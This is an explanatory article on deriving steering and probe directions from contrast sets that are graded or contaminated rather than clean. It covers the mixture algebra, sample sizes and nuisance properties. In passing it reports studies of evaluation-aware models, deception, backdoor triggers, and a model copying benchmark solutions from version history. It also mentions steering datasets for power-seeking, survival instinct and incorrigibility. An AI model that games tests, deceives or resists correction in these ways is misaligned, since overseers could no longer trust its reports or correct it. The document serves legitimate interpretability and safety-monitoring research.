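# Extracting behavioral directions from pairs that differ in degree

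## Contrast pairs and the missing clean baseline

A behavioral direction is a vector that researchers use to represent one behavior inside a language model, such as flattering the user or refusing a request. They usually find it by running the model on examples that show the behavior and examples that do not, then subtracting one group's average internal state from the other's. This method needs examples free of the behavior, but often there are none, or the available ones differ from the rest in many other ways. A graded contrast instead compares examples that show more of the behavior with examples that show less.

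No single paper defines the method. Its parts come from statistics, interpretability research (the study of what happens inside neural networks) and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The names for its variants are descriptive, and other writers may use different names or none.

### Activations, directions and the difference of means

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates that list, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the final list to predict the next token. The intermediate lists are the model's activations. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, so an activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

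Researchers look for directions in that space because of an empirical regularity called the linear representation hypothesis. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes a weak version, in which some features lie roughly along straight lines, from a strong version, in which nearly all do. Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false for current models but finds plenty of evidence for the weak one. If flattery is represented this way, activations on flattering text lie further along some line than activations on plain text. Flattery is then the target feature, the property the direction should represent.

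To find the line, researchers write contrast pairs. One of Braun's behaviors is a preference for small rewards now over larger ones later. The prompt offers 10 dollars today or 100 dollars after a week. One copy ends with the letter of the impatient answer, the other with the letter of the patient answer, and everything before that letter is identical. Braun records the activation at the letter, in layer 13, for 250 such pairs. The direction is the difference of means:

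v = (average activation on examples with the behavior) − (average activation on examples without it)

The examples can also be free text. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) instructs a model to show a trait or to avoid it, and averages the activations over all the tokens of each response before subtracting.

Suppose an activation had only three numbers. Two flattering answers give (6, 2, 1) and (4, 4, 3), which average to (5, 3, 2). Two plain answers give (2, 1, 1) and (0, 5, 1), which average to (1, 3, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (4, 0, 1). The second number varies between 1 and 5 across the answers, but this variation has nothing to do with flattery and cancels in the averages. The small difference in the third number may come from flattery or just from the flattering answers being longer, and we can't tell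 which from these averages.

One of the two main uses of a direction is as a probe, which measures the feature in a new activation. The score comes from multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The flattering average above scores 22 and the plain one scores 5. A new activation of (4, 2, 1) scores 17, which is closer to the flattering average. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds and where, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their more recent use as safety monitors.

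The other use is steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding (4, 0, 1) to the plain average gives the flattering average. Real models respond less neatly, so researchers try several multiples; Zeng and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2.5. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, a model behaved differently when tested, and adding a vector made it act as it would in ordinary use.

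Some researchers instead train a classifier to separate the two sides of the pairs and use its weights as the direction. Others use the first principal component of the pair differences, the line along which they vary most. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared both methods with the difference of means on seven multiple-choice behaviors. The difference of means steered the model to the intended answer most often on all seven. On questions about refusal, it reached 90%, against 80% for the classifier and 64% for the principal component.

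Im and Li also prove that when adding the same vector to every negative example, the average difference brings them closest to their positive partners in mean squared error. This holds for any pairs, whatever separates the two sets, so what the vector represents depends mostly on the choice of examples.

### Why a clean baseline may be missing or misleading

The standard comparison is a clean contrast between one dataset that has the target feature and another that lacks it. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) defines its two datasets this way. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), an early method called Activation Addition took the difference between a single pair of prompts, and its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averaged over many pairs.

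Even a baseline free of the target feature can produce a misleading direction if the two sides differ in other ways. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing among the properties that often differ. Subtraction puts these nuisance properties into the direction along with the target feature. One dataset in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) contrasts textbook questions about theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe) with real user requests. The two sides are meant to differ in whether the model is being tested or used normally, but they also differ in topic, in tone and probably in tidiness. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) kept the task text fixed, rewrote the framing around it, and found that wording still mattered.

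In other cases the feature-free examples do not exist, or nobody can pick them out.

If the target feature is a model's recognition that it is being tested, the natural baseline is a set of prompts that read as real work, but models still classify many such prompts as tests. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated one in 2% of pairings, and in 7% after they refined the simulations. If the transcripts were indistinguishable, the rate would be 50%. Better wording may not solve this problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that there are many risky tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use, so the task itself gives grounds for suspicion.

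Real conversations don't guarantee a clean baseline either. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), genuine transcripts received average "this is a test" scores between 0.41 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on which family of models had written them. Both studies asked the models directly, so the figures measure what a model can tell when prompted and are only indirect evidence about its activations when nobody asks.

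Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen body of text, can make a model show a trait everywhere. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material and compares their activations with those of the original models on the first five tokens of unrelated text. The average difference still reflects the subject of the fine-tuning. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary", and adding it to the activations made the model answer a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with baking instructions.

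When a fine-tuned model shows the trait even on neutral prompts, those prompts cannot serve as a clean baseline. Subtracting one side of a contrast pair from the other removes whatever is equally present in both, so a contrast between two prompts cannot reveal it. A researcher who has the original model can compare the fine-tuned model with it instead, but the difference will also include everything else that the fine-tuning changed.

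Ordinary chat models pose a milder form of the problem. Zeng and colleagues scored Qwen3-8B on 53 traits from 0 to 100. Without steering, 24 traits already scored 70 or above, including empathy and all nine traits that concern carrying out tasks, and steering added little. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that instruction-tuned models may lean toward a target behavior before anyone intervenes. Telling such a model to drop the trait may only reduce it.

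Contrast pairs can also lack the examples that show the behavior. When Zeng and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write "evil" examples, it refused, so they had a baseline but nothing to compare it with.

Logs of real use contain misbehavior at low and unknown rates, and nobody has labeled it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and found 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns of a GPT-5.4 fault they call "calculator hacking". They could count these cases only because another model graded the responses. User complaints would not have been an adequate substitute. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that AI judges found some faults that appeared to be imperceptible to the people in the conversation.

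When a behavior is rare, a random sample of the logs is a nearly clean baseline, but the researcher lacks a set of examples that show the behavior. A random sample isn't a clean baseline for a common behavior such as flattery, because much of the sample contains it. However, researchers often have groups of logs that probably differ in how often the behavior occurs, such as the logs of two models.

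*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) searches for unknown misbehavior on that principle. It highlights actions that are more common in one group of logs than in the others. On the coding benchmark Commit0, it found a cluster in which MiniMax-M2.5 copied solutions from the project's version history. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Hodoscope compares text summaries, not activations, so it supports graded contrasts only by analogy. But it does show that comparing unlabeled groups with different rates of a behavior can expose that behavior even when nobody had described it in advance.

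### Mixture contrasts and intensity contrasts

A baseline set is contaminated if it contains the target feature. In a graded contrast, both sides can be contaminated, as long as one side has more of the feature than the other. The size of that difference is the gap. A side can have "more" of the feature in two ways, which rest on different assumptions.

In a mixture contrast, the two sets contain different shares of examples that have the feature. For example, one set might have 80 answers that flatter the user and 20 that do not, while the other has 20 that flatter and 80 that do not. The individual answers don't need labels. The method assumes constant groups, meaning that each kind of answer has the same average activation in both sets. If so, the difference of means points in the same direction as a clean contrast would and is 60% as long. If the flattering answers are mostly about users'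 poems in one set and business plans in the other, the assumption can fail, and the extracted direction then also includes the difference between those topics.

In an intensity contrast, every example has the feature, but one set has it more strongly. Suppose all 100 answers in the lower set call the user's poem "nice" before suggesting changes, and all 100 in the higher set call it a masterpiece. The level of flattery is constant within each set, but neither set provides a baseline without flattery. The contrast therefore works only if going from mild to extravagant praise moves the activations in the same direction as going from no praise to mild praise.

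This requires more of the model than that a direction exists. For features with a natural order, such as size or sentiment, Braun treats distance along a direction as a continuous measure of how strongly the feature is present, but warns that the effect may level off beyond some point. Braun also cites experiments on small networks in which different distances along one line represented different categories rather than degrees of one thing. Flattery might not follow a straight line either, because extravagant praise may read as sarcasm. A contrast between mild and extravagant praise would then capture a good deal of sarcasm.

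A single instruction can produce either kind of contrast. A model told to flatter a little might put mild praise in every answer, or it might flatter heavily in half of them and not at all in the rest. Both behaviors could average 50 on a 100-point flattery scale, but the individual scores would cluster around 50 in the first case and near 0 and 100 in the second. That makes individual scores worth checking before deciding which assumption to defend.

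The dose is the amount of the feature that the experimenter puts in. The experimenter can prompt for a trait at different levels, from a hint to as much as possible. Test scenarios can vary in realism, from an obvious exam question to a simulation with the files and tools of a real job. Some fine-tuned models have a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular phrase or pattern. For these models, the experimenter can include only part of the trigger. In each case, the same model processes both sides of the pair.

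An experimenter can fine-tune one copy of a model on data that is 10% bad and another on data that is 50% bad, then compare their activations on the same prompts. These percentages do not determine how often either copy misbehaves, so comparing the activations does not necessarily contrast two mixtures of good and bad behavior.

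## Deciding whether two contaminated sets can give the right direction

A mixture contrast gives the same direction as a clean one if each kind of answer has the same average activation in both sets. This takes only three lines of algebra to prove, but it is harder to judge whether the condition holds and whether the clean contrast itself gives the right direction.

### Why contamination shortens the direction without turning it

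Let s be the average activation on flattering answers and b the average on plain ones, so that the clean direction is s − b. If a share f1 of the first set flatters and a share f2 of the second does, the two sets have the averages

m1 = f1 s + (1 − f1) b

m2 = f2 s + (1 − f2) b

and the difference between them is

m1 − m2 = (f1 − f2)(s − b).

In the earlier three-number example, the flattering average was (5, 3, 2) and the plain average was (1, 3, 1), so the clean direction was (4, 0, 1). A set with 80% flattery averages (4.2, 3, 1.8), and a set with 20% averages (1.8, 3, 1.2). Their difference is (2.4, 0, 0.6), which is 0.6 times the clean direction.

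Every mixture of the two groups has its average on the line through s and b. For example, the average of a set with 80% flattery lies four fifths of the way from b to s. Two sets with different shares of flattery give two points on that line, which is enough to fix its direction. One set is not enough, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

Only the difference between the two sets' shares of flattery matters here, so flattery can be in the majority in both. Shares of 95% and 60% give the same vector as shares of 40% and 5%.

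Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) derive the same relation for whole probability distributions in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*. They were working on a detector for nuclear material that registers both neutrons and gamma rays. Fission emits the two together and background radiation adds more, so even a laboratory cannot collect a pure sample of either. A strong gamma source gives a nearly pure gamma set, but about half of the "neutron" set may be gamma rays. Dividing the difference between the two contaminated distributions by f1 − f2 gives the difference between the pure ones.

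Activation research already uses one contrast of this kind, usually without treating it as contaminated. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common shortcut for cases where matched counterexamples are missing, which is to subtract the average over the full dataset from the average over the examples with the behavior. The full dataset includes these examples. If they make up 30% of it, the result points in the same direction as the difference between them and the rest, but is 70% as long. The groups are constant by construction, since the same examples with the behavior appear on both sides.

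The formula also covers intensity contrasts, with doses in place of f1 and f2, if the average activation moves along a straight line as the dose rises. It describes true averages, but averages over a finite sample have random error. That error does not shrink with the gap, so a small gap requires more examples.

### Classifying without labels

Particle physicists worked out a stronger version of this result. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce jets, which are sprays of particles that start from either a quark or a gluon. Nobody can label the jets in real data, and the simulations that supply labels get some details wrong. But different kinds of collision produce quark and gluon jets in different proportions. In the simulated collisions of *Energy Flow in Particle Collisions* (2020), quarks started 86.3% of the jets produced alongside a Z boson and 49.8% of the jets in collisions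 that produced two jets.

In *Classification without labels*, Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017) propose training a classifier to tell which of two such sets a jet came from, then using it unchanged to tell quark jets from gluon jets. They prove that the best possible classifier for the first task is also the best possible for the second.

The proof uses likelihood ratios. For any example x, let L be its probability among examples with the feature divided by its probability among examples without it. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no classifier does better than ranking examples by L: for any detection rate, that ranking gives the fewest false alarms. The same lemma applies to telling the two mixed sets apart, where the relevant ratio is

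L_mixed = (f1 L + 1 − f1) / (f2 L + 1 − f2).

The derivative of L_mixed with respect to L is (f1 − f2) / (f2 L + 1 − f2)², which is positive whenever f1 is larger than f2. L_mixed then rises with L, so the two ratios rank all examples in the same order.

The ratios themselves move closer together. With shares of 80% and 20%, an example that is four times as probable among flattering answers as among plain ones has a mixed ratio of about 2.1. The mixed ratio stays between 0.25 and 4, however strong the evidence in a single example. Blanchard and colleagues published an earlier version of this theorem, and Metodiev and colleagues credit them with it.

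The theorem requires the whole distribution of each group to be the same in both sets, whereas the difference of means requires only the group averages to match. But the theorem covers classifiers of any shape. It describes an ideal classifier with unlimited data, so Metodiev and colleagues ran two tests to see how close a real one comes.

In the first test, each example was a single number drawn from one of two normal distributions. The numbers were sorted into 50 bins, and the classifiers were trained on sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The shares f1 and f2 were varied while keeping f2 = 1 − f1. With enough examples and shares far enough apart, the classifier trained on mixed sets matched the one trained on pure sets. It did poorly when the sets were small or the shares were close to each other.

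The second test used simulated quark and gluon jets, with five measurements per jet and a small neural network with two layers of 30 nodes. Metodiev and colleagues trained one network on 150,000 pure examples and another on mixed sets that were 80% and 20% quark. The two performed almost equally well, and both beat any of the five measurements alone. The mixed sets were made by shuffling pure ones together, so by design the quark jets had the same distribution in both sets, as did the gluon jets. The test shows that a real network can tolerate heavy contamination, but it doesn't cover cases where the groups themselves differ between the sets.

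In *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier from Only Unlabeled Data*, Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove that no reweighting of a single unlabeled set can give an unbiased estimate of the error rate for every classifier, even if the set's share of positive examples is known. Two unlabeled sets with different shares can, provided the researcher knows both shares and the share in the population where the classifier will be used.

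They then trained image classifiers on pairs of unlabeled sets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error was 2.31% with shares of 90% and 10%, 3.01% with 80% and 20%, and 4.24% with 70% and 30%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the errors for the same shares were 10.14%, 10.77% and 11.92%. Cutting the gap between the shares from 0.8 to 0.4 raised the error by less than two percentage points on both collections. Giving the method shares that were wrong by up to a fifth changed the MNIST errors by no more than 0.05 percentage points.

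These results are about classifiers of jets and pictures, so they apply to activations only by analogy. But the algebra for averages holds for any list of numbers, including activations, as long as the groups are constant.

### What the two sets do not reveal

Two unlabeled sets do not determine which way the direction points, so someone has to know which set contains more flattery. If the researcher has the order backwards, the vector points toward plainness. Wu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision*, build a method on that one piece of knowledge. In their example, measuring the exact rates of a disease in two regions would take many careful diagnoses, but it may be obvious which region has the higher rate. The method provisionally labels everything in the higher set positive and everything in the lower set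 negative. It then selects the examples whose labels look most reliable and uses them to estimate the share of positives in each set.

The length of the clean direction is also unknown. A difference of (2.4, 0, 0.6) could come from shares of 80% and 20% with a clean direction of (4, 0, 1), from shares of 65% and 35% with (8, 0, 2), or from two pure sets with (2.4, 0, 0.6). Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott (2019), in *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models*, prove that without further assumptions there are generally infinitely many solutions of this kind. This hardly matters for steering, because researchers try several multiples of the vector anyway.

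Contamination matters more for a probe, which needs a threshold. On the clean direction, flattering answers score 22 on average and plain ones 5, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 13.5. Sets with 90% and 50% flattery average 20.3 and 13.5 on the same scale, so their midpoint is 16.9. With that threshold, the probe would classify a flattering answer that scores 15 as plain.

A partial remedy doesn't require knowing the shares. Blanchard and colleagues show that wherever the two contaminated distributions are equally dense, the two pure ones are too, so a researcher can plot the probe scores of each set, scale the two curves to the same area, and put the threshold where they cross. If higher scores always mean stronger evidence of flattery, this threshold minimizes the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Meeting any other target, such as a false alarm rate of 1%, requires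 knowing the shares.

Metodiev and colleagues get the error rates from two small extra sets whose shares are known. Suppose these hold 80% and 20% flattery, and the probe flags 62% of the first and 23% of the second. If D is the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

0.8 D + 0.2 F = 0.62

0.2 D + 0.8 F = 0.23

which gives D = 75% and F = 10%. Someone still has to establish the shares of the small sets, probably by reading the answers, but the large sets can stay unlabeled.

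If nobody can label even a small set, the remaining option is to assume something about the groups. Mutual contamination models treat each observed set as a mixture of pure groups, with both the groups and the proportions unknown. Blanchard and colleagues' condition for recovering both from the data is mutual irreducibility, which means that neither pure group can be a mixture containing some of the other. Roughly, some activations must come almost only from flattering answers, and others almost only from plain answers.

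Suppose the condition holds, and that the lower set is a quarter as dense as the higher set among activations typical only of flattery. Plain answers contribute nothing there, so f2 / f1 = 1/4. Suppose also that the higher set is a quarter as dense as the lower set among activations typical only of plain answers, so (1 − f1) / (1 − f2) = 1/4. Solving the two equations gives f1 = 80% and f2 = 20%.

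Of all the solutions that fit the data, this one has the most contamination and the most widely separated groups. If the assumption is false, and even the most flattering-looking activations sometimes come from plain answers, the method overstates the contamination and makes the clean direction too long. Two normal distributions satisfy the assumption exactly when their spreads are equal, and otherwise violate it by an amount that quickly becomes negligible as their averages move apart. A few hundred examples are too few to estimate densities in 4,096 dimensions, so in practice a researcher would have to use the one-dimensional probe scores, where the two groups may overlap more.

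Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, extend the approach to many sets with known shares. They pair the sets and weight each pair in proportion to its size and the square of the gap between its two shares. Like the original approach, theirs assumes that the two groups are the same in every set.

### Adding a nuisance property

So far s − b has stood for flattery alone, but a clean contrast also picks up nuisance properties, and a mixture contrast reproduces them faithfully. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that some imbalance may remain even after the data is balanced. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an "age" direction from prompts about, for example, a young woman and an old man. Steering an image generator with this direction changed people's gender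 along with their age.

To see what grading does to such a flaw, suppose that flattery adds a vector t to an answer's activation and that being long adds another vector u. Suppose also that the two effects simply add up, so that length changes flattering and plain answers alike. The gap in the target is the difference between the two sets' shares of flattering answers, and the gap in the nuisance is the difference between their shares of long answers. The contrast is then

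(gap in target) × t + (gap in nuisance) × u.

Multiplying both gaps by the same number changes only the length of the contrast. Its direction depends on the ratio of the nuisance gap to the target gap. If t and u are perpendicular and equal in length, that ratio is the tangent of the angle between the contrast and t.

| Contrast | Gap in target | Gap in nuisance | Angle from t |
|---|---|---|---|
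| Clean: 90% of flattering and 10% of plain answers are long | 1 | 0.8 | about 39° |
| The same clean sets, mixed to 65% and 35% flattery | 0.3 | 0.24 | about 39° |
| Graded: 65% and 35% flattery, 55% and 50% long | 0.3 | 0.05 | about 9° |
| Graded: 65% and 35% flattery, 65% and 35% long | 0.3 | 0.3 | 45° |

Steering with the clean direction strongly enough to add one t also adds 0.8 of u. Adding the same amount of t with the nearly balanced graded direction adds only a sixth of u, even though both sides of that contrast contain a lot of flattery.

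A graded contrast improves on a clean one only if it shrinks the nuisance gap by a larger factor than the target gap. In the second row, mixing the original sets together shrinks both gaps by the same factor, so the angle doesn't change. The last row is worse than the clean contrast because the sets now differ as much in length as in flattery.

The relative strength of the two properties also matters. If u were three times as long as t, the contrast in the third row would be about 27 degrees off rather than 9. Length or language may well change activations more than a subtle behavior does, so a small imbalance in either can cause more error than a large imbalance in a property that changes them little.

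In some datasets, the two gaps always change together. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes for truth that researchers fit on contexts where the model answers truthfully. In those contexts the correct answer and the model's answer are always the same, so the probe may be detecting either one. A graded contrast within such data would not help, because both gaps would change equally. The paper recommends including contexts in which the model deceives, where the two answers differ. It also cites earlier work in which a truth direction from affirmative statements alone mixed truth with a second property that depends on whether a sentence contains a negation. Adding negated statements separated the two properties.

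### When the groups change between sets

All of this assumes constant groups. Suppose instead that every activation in the first set, flattering or plain, is shifted by a vector d relative to the second. Then

m1 − m2 = (f1 − f2)(s − b) + d.

The gap multiplies the clean direction but not the shift d. If d is at right angles to the clean direction and a tenth as long, the contrast is about 6 degrees from the clean direction with a gap of 1, about 9 degrees with a gap of 0.6, and 45 degrees with a gap of 0.1. Two sets with equal shares would still produce a vector, made up entirely of the shift. In terms of the earlier criterion, d is a nuisance whose gap stays the same while the target gap shrinks.

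The two groups can also shift by different amounts. The error is then a weighted average of the two shifts, where the weight on the flattering answers' shift is the average share of flattering answers in the two sets.

Physicists have measured how constant their groups are. In *Investigating the Topology Dependence of Quark and Gluon Jets*, Bright-Thonney and Nachman (2018) simulated a million collisions for each of six processes and compared jets of the same type across them. Their measure of separation runs from 0% for identical distributions to 100% for distributions that do not overlap. Quark jets from different processes differed by at most 2%, and by about 1% or less on the more robust measurements. Quark and gluon jets from the same process differed by 20–30%. *An operational definition of quark and gluon jets* (2018) also finds very similar groups when it simulates the two kinds of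 sets that physicists most often compare.

This agreement was partly due to matching, since Bright-Thonney and Nachman had first reweighted the jets so that momentum and angle had the same distribution in every set. Imperfect measurement can also spoil the agreement. In simulations for *Disentangling Quarks and Gluons with CMS Open Data* (2022), quark jets near the beam line were almost identical to those far from it before they reached the detector, but differed considerably after the simulated detector recorded them, partly because its response depends on where a jet lands.

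Language models are a harder case. An activation depends on all the text before it, so any difference between the two sets, such as the topic or the length of the conversation, can shift the activations for both flattering and plain answers. The sets may also contain different varieties of the same behavior.

Deception is a documented example. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares the direction for lies that a model tells on its own with the direction for lies it tells on instruction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and near 0 if they are unrelated. For these two deception directions, it was 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions, or angles of about 59 and 64 degrees. Both cosines were well above the chance level of 0.011. Removing the direction that separates the spontaneous and instructed settings brought the deception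 directions closer together, so the setting accounted for part of the mismatch. If one set contained mostly instructed lies and the other mostly spontaneous ones, the direction extracted from them would include the difference between the two kinds of lie.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about truth, finding that some directions work across many subject areas and others in only one. It also finds that post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, moves lies told to please the user further from other kinds of falsehood.

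Groups can change within a single conversation too. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions and fitted a classifier to separate its activations on factual and false answers. To make the direction robust, they included prompts telling the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything wrongly. They then inserted conversations in which the model appears to claim consciousness or to describe the spiritual power of chakras. For general science questions, factual answers mostly stayed on the factual side of the direction. For questions about the topic of the conversation, factual and false answers swapped sides.

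The effect was similar whether Gemma had written its half of the consciousness conversation or the researchers had pasted in a script. A science fiction story in the context had a much weaker effect, and in a staged argument between two copies of a model, the activations flipped with each change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as the model playing a role, not as a change in what it knows. The 12B version of the model showed somewhat weaker changes, and the 4B version showed hardly any. Adding the same steering vector at different points in a conversation sometimes had opposite effects.

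In a mixture contrast, true answers in long role-play conversations and true answers in short factual exchanges may lie on opposite sides of the same direction. No choice of shares would fix this. The experiments covered only factuality and ethics in a small number of conversations, so they do not show how often flattery or other behaviors would flip. Shares of bad examples in training data are a separate problem because fine-tuning can change the groups themselves.

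There is also evidence of stability. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's true and false answers to 12 geography questions, and the probe then separated true from false answers about science and history without error. The same held for every other pairing of the three subjects. However, all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned that instead. Either way, the contrast held across topics while the format stayed fixed, which is a reason to use the same format for both sets.

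A third set allows a partial check. If three sets are mixtures of the same two groups, their averages must lie on one straight line. Katz-Samuels and colleagues make the corresponding point about whole distributions, that three linearly independent ones cannot all be mixtures of just two groups. So a researcher with sets at roughly 20%, 50% and 80% flattery can compare the direction from the first to the second with the direction from the second to the third. If they differ by more than sampling error, either the groups have changed between sets or a third group is present. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a nuisance property that rises in proportion to the flattery keeps the three averages on a line but turns that line away from t.

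## Setting the gap and the number of examples

Halving the gap between two sets halves the length of the vector that separates their averages, but the random error in those averages stays the same. A researcher therefore needs four times as many examples to keep the same accuracy. The number of examples needed grows as the inverse square of the gap.

### The price of a small gap

Suppose each of the 4,096 dimensions of an activation varies across examples with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. The average of n examples then has a variance of 1/n in each dimension, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2/n. The squared errors add up over all dimensions, so the error vector has an expected squared length of 2 × 4,096 / n. With 800 examples on each side, this is 10.24, so the error vector is about 3.2 long.

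In so many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. The true vector and the error therefore form the two short sides of a right triangle. If the clean difference has length 20 and the gap is g, then

cosine with the true direction ≈ 20g / √((20g)² + 8,192/n).

| Gap | Cosine with 800 examples per side | Examples per side needed for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | 0.99 | 800 |
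| 0.6 | 0.97 | about 2,200 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 5,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 80,000 |

Accepting slightly lower accuracy greatly reduces the number of examples needed. At a gap of 0.2, about 2,200 examples per side are enough for a cosine of 0.9. Mixing flattering and plain answers in one set also adds variation along the clean direction, but this mostly affects the estimated vector's length rather than its direction.

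Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of such directions falls as 1/N, where N is the number of randomly chosen baseline examples. The result covers the difference of means and several classifiers, and their experiments on images, tables and text agree. They treat the examples that show the concept as fixed because these are hard to collect; a typical concept in one widely used image collection has about 50. In the example above, having only 50 examples on one side leaves an error of length at least about 9, however many examples are on the other side. The cosine then cannot exceed 0.91 for a clean contrast or 0.40 for a gap of 0.2.

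Medical statisticians use the same rule when some patients in one arm of a trial receive the other arm's treatment. The protocol for *Intraoperative ultrasound-guided compared to stereotactic navigated ventriculoperitoneal shunt placement*, a trial of two ways to place a tube that drains fluid from the brain, divides the sample size by the square of the gap, (1 − drop-in rate − drop-out rate)². With rates of 5% and 1%, the sample rises from about 57 patients per group to 65.

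Torgerson (2001) argues that a larger sample can often overcome contamination. The usual alternative, randomizing whole groups of patients, requires fewer people only when contamination exceeds 30%. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* objects that extra patients do not restore an effect that contamination has diluted. This is a serious problem for a trial, which is meant to measure the size of the effect, but a researcher who only needs a direction can rescale the vector.

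### Matched pairs

Unrelated answers differ in topic, wording and much else. If each prompt supplies one answer to each side, the two answers share much of that variation, and it cancels in the subtraction. If the noise in the two halves of a pair has correlation ρ, the expected squared error is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.75 and a gap of 0.2, 800 pairs give a cosine of 0.93, compared with 0.78 with uncorrelated noise, and reaching 0.99 takes 5,000 pairs rather than 20,000. The average of the pair differences equals the difference of the averages, so the gain comes entirely from how the researcher collects the examples.

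Braun measured how quickly real vectors stabilize as pairs are added, using 36 multiple-choice datasets in which the two halves of a pair differ only in the final answer. For most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500, and 150 pairs raised it above 0.95. These cosines slightly overstate the agreement because the 500 pairs include the smaller sample. At a gap of 0.2 and with the same noise, reaching them would take 2,500 and 3,750 pairs instead of 100 and 150.

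In the datasets that steered best, the average pair difference was about twice as long as the resulting vector. In those that steered worst, it was more than four times as long. The extra length is mostly variation that cancels when the pairs are averaged. By the same right-triangle argument, reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes about 28 clean pairs for the best datasets and at least 140 for the worst. A gap of 0.2 raises these numbers to about 700 and 3,500.

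An extracted direction can have low noise and still be wrong. When Braun put an instruction to show or avoid the behavior before each question and recorded the activation before any answer, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets. But averaging over pairs that use the same instruction preserves the effects of its particular wording. Across seven prompt formats, vectors for the same behavior had pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86.

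### Steering with corrupted data

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted steering data to test how much corruption a vector can tolerate. They were concerned with faulty or malicious data, but some of their corrupted datasets are also mixture contrasts with known shares.

Anderson and colleagues used three models (the 3B version of Llama 3.2 and the 7B versions of Mistral and OLMo 2) and six behaviors: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, survival instinct, and incorrigibility (resistance to having one's goals changed). Each behavior had 1,000 multiple-choice pairs, 800 for computing the vector and 200 for testing it. The score measured how strongly the model favored the answer that shows the behavior, averaged over three runs. They tuned the steering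 strength on the clean vector and kept that strength fixed, so a shorter vector also steered more weakly.

If v is the clean vector and c is the corrupted share of the pairs, the algebra of shares predicts the following:

| Corruption | Expected difference of means | Effect on the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random text on both sides | (1 − c)v | Shorter |
| Swapped labels | (1 − 2c)v | Much shorter |
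| Pairs for another behavior, with vector w | (1 − c)v + cw | Turned toward w |

Random text was the least harmful. Anderson and colleagues replaced up to 40% of the data with strings of random characters about as long as the originals. The random strings have the same average on both sides, so they cancel out. The vector became shorter, but its direction hardly changed, and steering worked almost as well for most behaviors.

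Swapping the labels of 20% of the pairs produces sets with shares of 80% and 20%, a gap of 0.6. Swapping 40% leaves a gap of 0.2. As predicted, the vector shrank much more than with random text, while its direction again changed little. Steering became clearly weaker for most behaviors once the swapped share passed 20%. According to Anderson and colleagues, retuning the strength would almost eliminate the effect of this kind of corruption on steering.

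This is direct evidence that a contaminated contrast in a language model can keep its direction. The cosine is also higher than the 0.78 in the earlier example, which used unmatched data. The difference is plausible because these pairs were matched and the behaviors were chosen because they steer well. If the pair differences were twice as long as the vector, as in Braun's best datasets, 800 pairs with a gap of 0.2 would give a cosine of about 0.96. Swapping labels within one dataset also keeps the groups constant, while collecting two sets separately may not.

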